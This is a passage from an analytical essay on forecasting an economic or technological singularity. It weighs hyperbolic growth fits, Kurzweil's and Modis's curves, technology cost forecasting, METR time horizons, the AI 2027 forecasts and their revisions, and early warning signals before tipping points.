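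A series of growth modes could still lead to a singularity. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and goes through about as many doublings, it lasts about a hundredth as long, so, as Roodman points out, infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time. Hanson, however, expected physical limits to stop the sequence within decades. Smooth acceleration and growth modes differ more in how they account for the recent past. Sixty years of slower growth than the curve predicts is evidence against smooth acceleration. On Hanson's account, growth should be steady between transitions, so steady growth gives little information about when the next transition will come.

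### How much the early data can show

Both readings depend on figures for periods when nobody measured world output. The sources for ancient populations include Roman and Chinese censuses and, before about 200 BCE, archaeological remains. Open Philanthropy quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer used, as writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." By one indicator of uncertainty that Roodman uses, his figures could be off by 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE.

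Past output is even harder to estimate. The economic historian Brad DeLong (1998) made the series that Hanson used by multiplying Kremer's population estimates by income per person. He took modern incomes from the economist Angus Maddison and inferred earlier ones from a relationship between income and population growth, which Hanson says seemed to hold from about 1850 to 1950. Early GWP estimates therefore depend largely on population estimates, so fitting a hyperbola to both does not provide two independent tests. Roodman's own series has a similar weakness, because he filled the gaps by assuming that income and population rise and fall together. In his series, world income per person falls slightly over the century of the Black Death, although historians think that average incomes in Europe rose afterward because fewer people shared the land.

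In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that data this poor could not show that the growth rate had been proportional to population size for most of history. He fitted a power law to population data up to 1700, to keep industrialization from affecting the result. The exponent came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of about 1 but includes zero, which would mean exponential growth.

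Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong number, because a singularity requires only an exponent above zero, not an exponent of 1. He is right, so rejecting proportional growth does not reject the singularity. But Garfinkel's range also includes zero, which Roodman's reply does not resolve. Even a positive exponent would be of little use to a forecaster if it were very small. If *B* were 0.1 and growth were 3 per cent, the singularity would be more than 300 years away.

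Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that year-to-year noise hides an acceleration that long averages reveal. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. The population estimates show only about a fortyfold increase, and even very bad data are unlikely to be wrong by that much. Kremer's averages also show an acceleration: population grew by 0.037 per cent a year before the year 1 and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600. The growth rate roughly doubled while the typical population rose about twelvefold, which implies that the growth rate rose with population to the power of about 0.27. Growth therefore probably accelerated before industrialization, but much less than in proportion to population.

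A rise in the average growth rate does not show whether the acceleration was smooth. Garfinkel thought a few distinct surges were at least as plausible as a smooth acceleration. He cited studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to population, which suggest separate surges in different regions as intensive farming began. He also listed differences between industrial and farming societies, including their energy sources, schooling, financial institutions and organised research. Christiano answered that a long list makes an abrupt change harder to explain, because so many causes would have to change together. If they changed at different times, growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel thought they had changed within a few centuries, partly because some of them caused others.

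Better data for 1500 to 1800 might not settle whether growth accelerated continuously or in separate episodes. Maize and potatoes from the Americas fed many more people in Europe and Asia during those centuries, and this one-off gain would look like acceleration under either account. Roodman came to find episodic growth quite plausible, but he wanted a testable model of it.

### Dates for infinity

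The smooth reading at least produces dates, which people can compare with one another and with the calendar.

| Source | Fit | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | World output since 2 million BCE | 2004 |
| Roodman | DeLong's output series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 0 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Roodman | Own output series, 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2031 |
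| Roodman | Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 ± 16 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, with waves around the curve | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman | Output since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Johansen and Sornette | S&P share index, smooth curve | 2067 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, smooth curve | 2078 |
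| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

The first three dates in the table have passed, most recently von Foerster's, 13 November 2026. Hanson never endorsed the first date. He calculated it to show how badly a hyperbola, with an average error of 10 per cent, fitted compared with his modes.

Much of the spread in predicted dates comes from the trade-off between the exponent and the growth rate. At 3 per cent growth, the model reaches infinity in 33 years with an exponent of 1 and in 67 years with an exponent of 0.5, and the data are too noisy to rule out either. Small choices can therefore move the date a long way. Using annual instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950 moved Roodman's date from 2041 to 2060. Switching from output to population added more than a century, because population growth has slowed much more.

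The forecast also depends on the year in which the data end. Roodman's model put infinite output 31 years away when fitted to data up to 2000, and still 28 years away when fitted to data up to 2019. The date came only three years closer in nineteen years, as one would expect if the economy had stopped following the curve.

Johansen and Sornette's narrow range needs particular care because it leaves out a result that disagreed substantially. Their smooth curve for population gave 2078. Adding waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches improved the fit a great deal and moved the best date to 2056. To see how stable the date was, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data with different start and end points. Seven roughly agreed, which gave them 2052 ± 10. The version they left out stopped in 1970. It comes closest of the eight to a real forecasting test because it excludes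 the most recent history.

They also applied a more elaborate version of the curve to the Dow Jones index of American shares, which stood at around 11,000 in early 2000. The curve predicted 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised treating the extrapolation very cautiously. The index first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, so the earlier forecast was off by only a few years. But a forecast of steady growth of 6 or 7 per cent a year would have been about as accurate. The 2026 forecast, which required much faster growth, was badly wrong.

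The forecasters used overlapping population and output estimates, so the fact that several of their dates fall between 2040 and 2080 is weaker support than it seems. Their margins of error also don't account for the possibility that growth has already moved to a different pattern, which is the main dispute.

### Davidson's argument from ignorance

If neither reading is secure, a forecaster might try to draw conclusions without choosing between them. In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson asked whether GWP growth could exceed 30 per cent a year by 2100, which he called explosive growth. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and extending that trend rules out explosive growth. Over the past 10,000 years, however, GWP growth has accelerated. It passed 0.03 per cent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in about 1400 and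 3 per cent soon after 1900, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 per cent.

Davidson gave weight to both trends. He gave more weight to steady growth for the near future, because the data behind it are more recent and better, and more to acceleration for distant dates. He argued that it would be strange to rule out another rise in growth without a deeper understanding of why it rose before.

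This is a good argument against near-certainty, but it doesn't supply a probability. It supports the possibility of a slowdown equally well, and Davidson considered stagnation highly plausible. The timing of the three thresholds is also a poor guide to when growth might reach the next one. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking at that pace, growth would have reached 30 per cent by about 1950.

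Economists surveyed about growth to 2100 were far more confident than Davidson that it would stay low. All of them thought it at least 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average. Davidson noted that the survey had shown them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and had not asked about explosive growth. The economists also rated their expertise at about 6 out of 10. Their answers are reasonable evidence of what people expect after looking at the twentieth century, but they do not show that the economists had considered the longer record and rejected it as a guide.

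Davidson thought that before about 1880, more ideas produced more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as we would expect if he is right. If AI systems could do the work of additional people, including research, more output could again produce more researchers and the loop could restart. On this account, the past acceleration shows what such a loop can do. But we can't use the historical curve to predict when the next acceleration would start, because that depends on when machines can replace people in the loop.

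### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of that replacement in economic statistics. William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, first circulated the paper in 2015. He argues that the outcome depends mainly on how easily information technology can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour. If it substitutes easily, businesses use more of it as it becomes cheaper, and growth in the whole economy rises towards the much faster growth of computing. If it does not, overall growth is limited by tasks that still need people, such as hairdressing, which even free computing would not make much faster.

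If substitution is easy, productivity growth should accelerate, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital rather than workers should rise towards 100 per cent. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that productivity growth was slowing instead. One commenter there counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

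These tests are better than fitting a curve to GWP because they examine the proposed mechanism. They gave good reason to doubt that a singularity was already under way when he wrote, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the century. Turning a slowly rising share into a date assumes that the share will keep rising at the same pace, and a new technology that substitutes for labour far better than earlier computers did could change that pace. The 2021 version also predates most of the spread of AI systems that can write and program, so its results need updating before anyone uses them to judge current technology.

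### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about which class to use for advanced AI. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry. Those transitions made growth perhaps a hundred times faster, but each drew on many innovations that spread between people and places. He therefore expected a new growth mode to involve much of the world economy, with no single project leaving everyone else behind.

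Yudkowsky thought this class left out the most important difference. Farmers and factory owners had essentially the same brains as the hunters before them, so the economic record doesn't show what happens when the intelligence doing the inventing improves itself. He considered the evolution of the human brain a closer comparison, and expected that one AI system might improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world and no one could catch up.

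Both men expected change far faster than anything in modern history, but their reference classes led them to opposite conclusions about how widely it would be shared. Someone who groups AI with electricity and computers would expect very little change in the trend, since output per person in the United States has grown by an average of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, even with the arrival of both. AI belongs to all of these classes in some respect, so a forecaster who chooses one has to say which feature caused the earlier outcomes and whether AI shares it. That is again an argument from mechanism. Yudkowsky's class is also a weak basis for a forecast because it contains hardly any cases.

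Even when forecasters agree on the cases, they have to decide whether to weight them by years or by doublings of gross world product (GWP). The period since 1900 is only 1 per cent of the time since 10,000 BCE, so measured in years, a century of steady growth looks like a brief pause in the acceleration. But about five of the roughly fifteen doublings since 10,000 BCE came after 1900. Measured in doublings, the steady period is a third of the record and much stronger evidence that the growth pattern changed.

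A forecaster applying Hanson's method in 1700, with his figures for hunting and farming, would have had one past transition to work from, in which growth sped up 246 times. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by 246 gives a next doubling time of 3.7 years. The economy's doubling time eventually fell to 15 to 20 years, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of four or five. Extending the farming trend would have been too slow by a factor of about fifty. But choosing 1700 favors the method, because we know that a transition followed. Someone who made the same forecast in 4000 BCE would have waited more than 5,000 years for the transition.

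## Technology trends and the thresholds read off them

World output covers everything from haircuts to microchips, so it is an imprecise measure for dating a transition that machines would cause. Many forecasters instead follow one technology, usually computing, and name a level at which they expect everything else to change. This threshold argument can fail if the technology reaches that level later than expected, or if little else changes when it does.

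### Kurzweil's price for a human brain

The best-known thresholds come from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). His law describes a feedback loop in which people use the best tools of one stage to build the tools of the next, so progress speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds it up further. Progress from any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and levels off, but engineers then switch to a new method and growth continues. Kurzweil counted five methods in computing by then: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

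His main evidence was the price of calculation in 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He fitted a double exponential:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000. To get a date from the curve, Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The formula reaches that level in 2023 and the level of ten billion brains, still for $1,000, in 2049.

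He also claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. (That figure applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000.) None of these curves becomes infinite, and he agreed that mathematically there is no discontinuity. He called the singularity the "nearly vertical phase" of growth, but where such a curve starts to look vertical depends on the scale of the graph. Any break would have to come from what computers can do at a certain level.

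We can now check some of the dates. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain by 2010. IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012, only two years late, but no transition followed. That year's most important advance for AI was AlexNet, an image-recognition program trained on two gaming graphics cards.

The $1,000 forecast did worse. In 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost about $1,600, or very roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 80 trillion standard calculations a second, 1/250 of the forecast, or about 1/30 if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. If performance doubled every two years, such cards would take another 10 to 16 years to reach the forecast. Despite this shortfall, AI systems can now write software and prove theorems, using much more expensive machines.

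So people did not get the expected effect when they crossed one threshold, though they got some of it without crossing the other. Kurzweil could explain this because he called hardware necessary but not sufficient and considered the software more important. That seems right, but it means his curve predicts a date only for the hardware.

### Modis and the missing ceilings

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks such curves are S-curves that have not started to flatten. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he accepted that new methods replace old ones, but argued that the whole series follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

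He also tried to estimate how much growth could remain. When a logistic curve has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). At 13 per cent of the ceiling the difference is 15 per cent, which he considered big enough to notice. He argued that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet have serious effects on society, and compared it to a seedling small enough for rabbits to eat. From a few examples, he concluded that a trend that is already transforming society has at most about 14-fold growth left.

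I don't find the seedling rule convincing, because it would make a technology's effect depend on its eventual ceiling, while people respond to what it can do now. Modis's forecasts also fared badly. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off. His latest data point, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion, and Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many. He also put the ceiling for internet use outside the United States and the European Union at 33 per cent of the population, but more than two-thirds of the world's people are now online.

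His two curves for world population show why the ceilings are unreliable. The one he fitted to data since 1900 flattens during this century. The one he fitted to the past two thousand years levels off around 2700 at 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 per cent. Exponential growth ends, as he says, but an S-curve fitted before growth starts to slow is a poor guide to the level it will reach.

### The milestone chart

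Kurzweil also extended his law far beyond computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted major events from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, with the time since each event on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. Toward the present, the time between events shrinks from billions of years to decades, and the reader naturally wonders what happens when the gaps reach zero.

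One version of the chart used a list by Modis, who grouped 302 events from fifteen timelines into 28 clusters, his "canonical milestones". Modis acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent, that he had supplied the dates for one himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class.

The chart also contains no separate measurement of change. Modis assumed that all milestones were equally important and defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The amount of change is therefore a constant divided by the gap to the next milestone. Inserting an extra milestone shortens the gaps and raises the calculated change.

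He fitted two curves to the result. On the exponential curve, change roughly doubles with each milestone, so each gap is about half as long as the one before, and the gaps add up to a finite time. This curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days in 2022, and infinite change within a year of that. On the logistic curve, the next milestones come in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The exponential forecast has failed. Whether the logistic forecast is doing well depends on what counts as a milestone. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a milestone on the scale of the steam engine, it came 13 years after the first date on the exponential curve and 11 years before the first on the logistic curve.

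Modis himself raised a simpler explanation for the pattern. People remember recent events better, so any list of important events will be crowded towards the end. For example, an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet".

Suppose a historian pays less attention to older events, and so lists events that are each half as old as the previous one, such as 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years ago. The gap after an event of age *x* is then *x*/2, so events occur at a rate of 2/*x* per year. This rate follows a hyperbola with its singularity on the day the historian wrote the list, even if history never accelerated.

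### Korotayev's slowdown

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at HSE University in Moscow, found almost exactly this curve. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fitted the milestones on Kurzweil's chart with

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

where *t* is the year and the rate is in milestones per year. The curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation, against 28 per cent for an exponential. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil kept calling the pattern exponential and apparently never noticed that his own chart contained a true mathematical singularity.

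Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently of Modis and from different sources. The fitted curve was 1.886 divided by the time remaining until a singularity in 2027, with that time raised to a power very close to 1. Von Foerster's population curve has nearly the same exponent and date. Korotayev had doubted both lists, but this agreement persuaded him that they reflect a real regularity in four billion years of evolution.

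The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The two lists match poorly for long stretches. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, often for different events. If different events produce the same curve, the curve may well come from the way people choose events. A constant close to 2 means that each milestone is about half as far from the singular date as the one before, as in the example of fading attention. Since the gap after an event can't be longer than the time since it happened, old events tend to have long gaps on any list.

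The singularity date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Moving it from 2029 to 2045 changes the fitted rate for the Renaissance by only 3 per cent and the rate for the first animals hardly at all. Korotayev reports that Panov's method gave 2004, and that the historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, had calculated 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The 2004 and 1921 dates fall suspiciously soon after the calculations were done.

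Korotayev reads 2029 as an inflexion point, after which the pace of change declines, and does not expect anything explosive around that date. He thinks the decline began some decades early, because world population followed the same kind of curve until its growth slowed in the early 1970s. His evidence for the slowdown is therefore the population record, along with some similar evidence on economic growth and innovation. It does not come from the list of milestones, which ends in the 1990s and so cannot show whether milestones have become rarer since.

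### Watching whatever is about to peak

Forecasters choose which quantities to plot as well as which events. Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, recalled that people first worried about the population explosion. When population growth slowed, they plotted energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He suspected that people always focus most on whatever is about to peak, because its growth is most impressive then, and that all of history then looks like preparation for it. He also remembered calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

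This is a good reason to distrust a trend that has just become famous, but it is not a reliable way to predict when it will peak. Computing was the fashionable trend when Chislenko wrote, and it has kept growing in the 28 years since.

### How well trends forecast technology

A fairer test would check forecasts against outcomes for many technologies, including ones that have attracted little attention. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues did this for the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They compared six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before some past date and comparing its forecast with later costs. The most accurate was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage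 each year, was nearly as accurate.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because they imply the same path when production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The difference would matter if investment stopped growing, because progress would then continue under Moore's law but slow down under Wright's.

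Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that a bad year shifts all later costs as well. If yearly shocks have a typical size *K* and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, the average squared error after *τ* years is about

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

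The *τ* term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the trend. If the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead. Twenty years ahead, the *τ*²/*m* term is four times as large as the *τ* term.

They tested this on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead. Squared errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Using their correction for this, the forecast for solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, looks like this:

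| Years ahead | Median forecast | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.01 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19–1.28 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.29 |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.18 |

By 2024, wholesale buyers were paying around ten cents, well below the forecast's median but inside its range. I think an honest trend forecast looks roughly like this one, which got the direction right and was uncertain by a factor of four either way after a decade.

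Trends broke in some of these histories too, but Farmer and Lafond found that the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. There are two reasons to be a bit less optimistic. First, they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. Second, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the sample, with its cost falling by more than half each year, but its yearly shocks were about as large as its yearly progress.

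### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden leaps in technology and reported on 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, clearly brought more progress than another century on the old trend would have. Grace counted another five clear jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress on the old trend, and 48 departures from trends that were too uncertain to judge.

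According to a figure quoted in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, 32 per cent of the trends AI Impacts (2015) studied had at least one large, clear jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and describes the result as a loose upper bound on the rate for technology in general.

The rate applies even less well to AI, because the group measures jumps in years of earlier progress. If a technology improves by 0.1 per cent a year, a sudden gain of 10 per cent equals almost a century of progress. If it grows tenfold every year, a jump of only ten years would require a ten-billion-fold gain. Large jumps by this measure are therefore common on slow trends and almost impossible on very fast ones, even though ordinary growth on a very fast trend can disrupt people's plans just as much.

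A big jump doesn't guarantee big consequences either. Nuclear weapons changed world politics, but the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship also on the list, was several times the size of any earlier ship and mostly lost money for its owners.

### METR's horizon and the 16-hour limit

Forecasters of AI progress most often extend the curve of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR's revised estimates shorten the horizon's doubling time from seven months to about 3.6 months. Some forecasters take this acceleration as a sign of superexponential growth, though a single switch to a faster exponential would also fit.

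The choice makes little difference at first but a large difference later. The table shows how many months it takes for an AI to get from a horizon of 16 hours to longer ones. In the last column, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doublings that shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
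| One working month | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| One working year | 49 | 25 | 19 |
| 100 working years | 95 | 49 | 27 |
| Infinite | never | never | 36 |

I started the table at 16 hours because METR's tasks can only measure up to about that length. METR has too few longer tasks, and new ones are expensive because somebody has to find out how long they take a person. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will handle year-long projects is therefore extrapolating across the range that the tests don't cover.

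### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most widely read forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes better at coding than any human engineer in early 2027, AI research then speeds up many times over, and superintelligence follows around the end of that year. *AI 2027* relied heavily on METR's trend to date the superhuman coder. It based the later events on estimates of how much such a coder would accelerate research, for which there was no trend to extend.

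One version of the group's model assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the last. A physicist who writes as titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The doubling times add up to ten times the first, so if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months, whether AI can currently manage tasks of an hour or of a second. The model's forecast therefore barely depended on the measurement it was supposed to extrapolate. Titotal also showed that the curve fitted METR's earlier data badly.

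Two arguments support the assumption that successive doublings of an AI's time horizon will get shorter. Someone who can run a three-month project can usually run a six-month one, so longer tasks may stop getting much harder at some point. And if an AI became better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon would be infinite by definition. Neither argument shows that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, or that the shortening has begun.

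The AI Futures Project replaced the model at the end of 2025, and its forecast dates moved later, but they have since moved earlier again. Its current milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date of its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update in 2026 changed little, though the group thought its evidence had improved.

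In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasters moved their predicted dates much earlier. All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development considerably. Before the update, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

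A forecast that moves by a year or more in each direction within two years is not very precise. I don't hold the revisions against the group, because it makes them publicly and explains them. The change in the evidence it uses is more interesting. The November update relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. That is direct evidence about the feedback loop, whereas using a time horizon as evidence requires an assumption about what an AI with that horizon could do.

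### Two other measures

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this release added roughly four months of progress at that rate. This is good evidence that AI progress has not stalled, but no score on the index marks a point where we should expect a particular change. Nobody knows what a score of 200 would mean for the economy. Steady growth in points also does not show whether the underlying abilities are growing steadily, because the pace of growth in points depends on how the scale is built.

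OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

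Agents that succeed about half the time on OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours have a horizon of about three hours, if we apply METR's definition loosely. Eight months earlier, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The models and tasks differ, and researchers may give agents the awkward jobs, but a gap this large suggests that horizons measured on tidy test tasks overstate what AI can do in a working laboratory. AI may therefore reach a threshold on METR's scale well before it has the effect that forecasters associate with that threshold.

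### What happens at the threshold

None of these trends by itself implies that reaching a certain level will set off a break. Chislenko gave an example in which it might not. If programmers can simulate a small insect today and have computers a million times as powerful in forty years, they may only be able to simulate many insects very fast. More of the measured quantity helps only if a lack of it was holding progress back.

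The usual reason to expect a break from the trend in AI is that AI will improve itself. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this claim is extraordinary and so needs strong evidence, and that several ordinary facts about research count against it.

Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. His leading example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But this example is better evidence for accelerating growth than against it. Research effort doubled about four times while transistor density doubled about 22 times. In Jones's equation for the growth of ideas, that makes β, the exponent for rising difficulty, only about a fifth of λ, the exponent for research effort. If better chips could supply all the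 labour for designing the next ones, the extra labour would easily outweigh the extra difficulty, and growth would accelerate.

Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is much stronger, because better chips don't remove the need to build factories and run experiments. Suppose AI does a share *p* of research work instantly, while people do the rest at the old speed. Research then runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. If *p* is 46 per cent, that is only 1.9 times as fast. If the last tenth of the work can't be automated, research can never run more than ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest.

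The same formula also shows why a bottleneck need not prevent a dramatic acceleration. The odds of success on OpenAI's tasks, *p*/(1 − *p*), rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. If they kept growing by the same factor every seven months, agents would complete 71 per cent of the tasks by May 2027 and 87 per cent by December 2027. If these were shares of all research work, research would be 3.4 and then 7.9 times as fast as with people alone. This illustration rests on only two data points and is surely too generous, since longer tasks are harder and AI takes time as well. But in it research speeds up smoothly from the start, without a threshold, and most of the gain comes late, when little human work remains.

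Thorstad also argues that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly while their hardware improved exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so the linear trend partly reflects the scale. This objection doesn't apply to his weather forecasting example, where the gain is measured in days. Useful forecasts have lengthened by only about one day per decade. It is unclear whether AI research is more like chess or weather, and the answer may well differ between designing an algorithm and waiting for an experiment.

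His remaining objection, that physical limits must eventually stop growth, is true but of little help in forecasting AI progress. AI could stop improving far short of any physical limit, or become enormously more capable before reaching one.

The demand for strong evidence was easier to press in 2024. AI now does a measurable share of AI research, so the feedback loop at least exists. But even a loop that fizzles out begins with a speed-up, because the first automated researchers add to the human ones. Whether the loop lasts depends on whether each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one faster or slower. With an *r* of 1.2 or 0.8, the change is only about 15 per cent per doubling, and forecasters would have to detect it while the companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people.

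## Whether data give warning before a break

A growth curve may show no sign of an approaching break, but the fluctuations around it sometimes change before the curve does. Climate scientists and ecologists have spent about twenty years trying to use these changes as a warning.

### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions moves a system into a different, lasting state. The system is like a ball in a bowl that stands next to a drop. When nudged, the ball rolls back to the bottom. As the bowl slowly flattens, the slope pushes the ball back more weakly, so each return takes longer, until the slope is gone and nothing brings the ball back. Researchers call this increase in recovery time critical slowing down.

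The simplest equation for it is

d*x*/d*t* = *c* − *x*²

where *x* is the state of the system and *c* measures how far conditions are from the tipping point. While *c* is positive, *x* settles at √*c*, where the right-hand side is zero. A small disturbance *d* then changes at a rate of about −2√*c* × *d*, so it fades at the rate 2√*c*. If a large disturbance pushes *x* below −√*c*, it keeps falling and never returns. As *c* shrinks, the resting point and this edge move together. They meet when *c* is zero, and the recovery rate is then zero as well.

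Real systems receive small disturbances all the time. When recovery is slow, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so their effects accumulate and *x* moves further from its resting point. This raises the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each value also retains much of the previous disturbance, which raises the autocorrelation, the correlation between successive values. For small, random disturbances of constant strength, the variance is proportional to 1 divided by the recovery rate.

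| *c* | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance, compared with the first row | Correlation with the value one time unit earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.82 |

Most of the warning comes late, because the variance has only doubled by the time conditions have moved three-quarters of the way to the tipping point. The square of the recovery rate is 4*c*, so if *c* falls steadily, the square falls in a straight line, and a forecaster can estimate the date of the tipping point by extending that line to zero.

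The signal appears in some models and ancient records. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found it up to 250 years before a collapse in a full climate model, after about 550 years of monitoring. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an excellent retrospective prediction, from Pacific sediments, of the shift from a greenhouse to an icehouse climate about 34 million years ago. But researchers chose such records because a transition followed. To learn how often the signal is a false alarm, they would have to run the same test on many records with no transition. Ecologists have a more basic difficulty, because *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that a large survey of field data rarely detected threshold responses.

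### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. If it collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, far short of 550 years.

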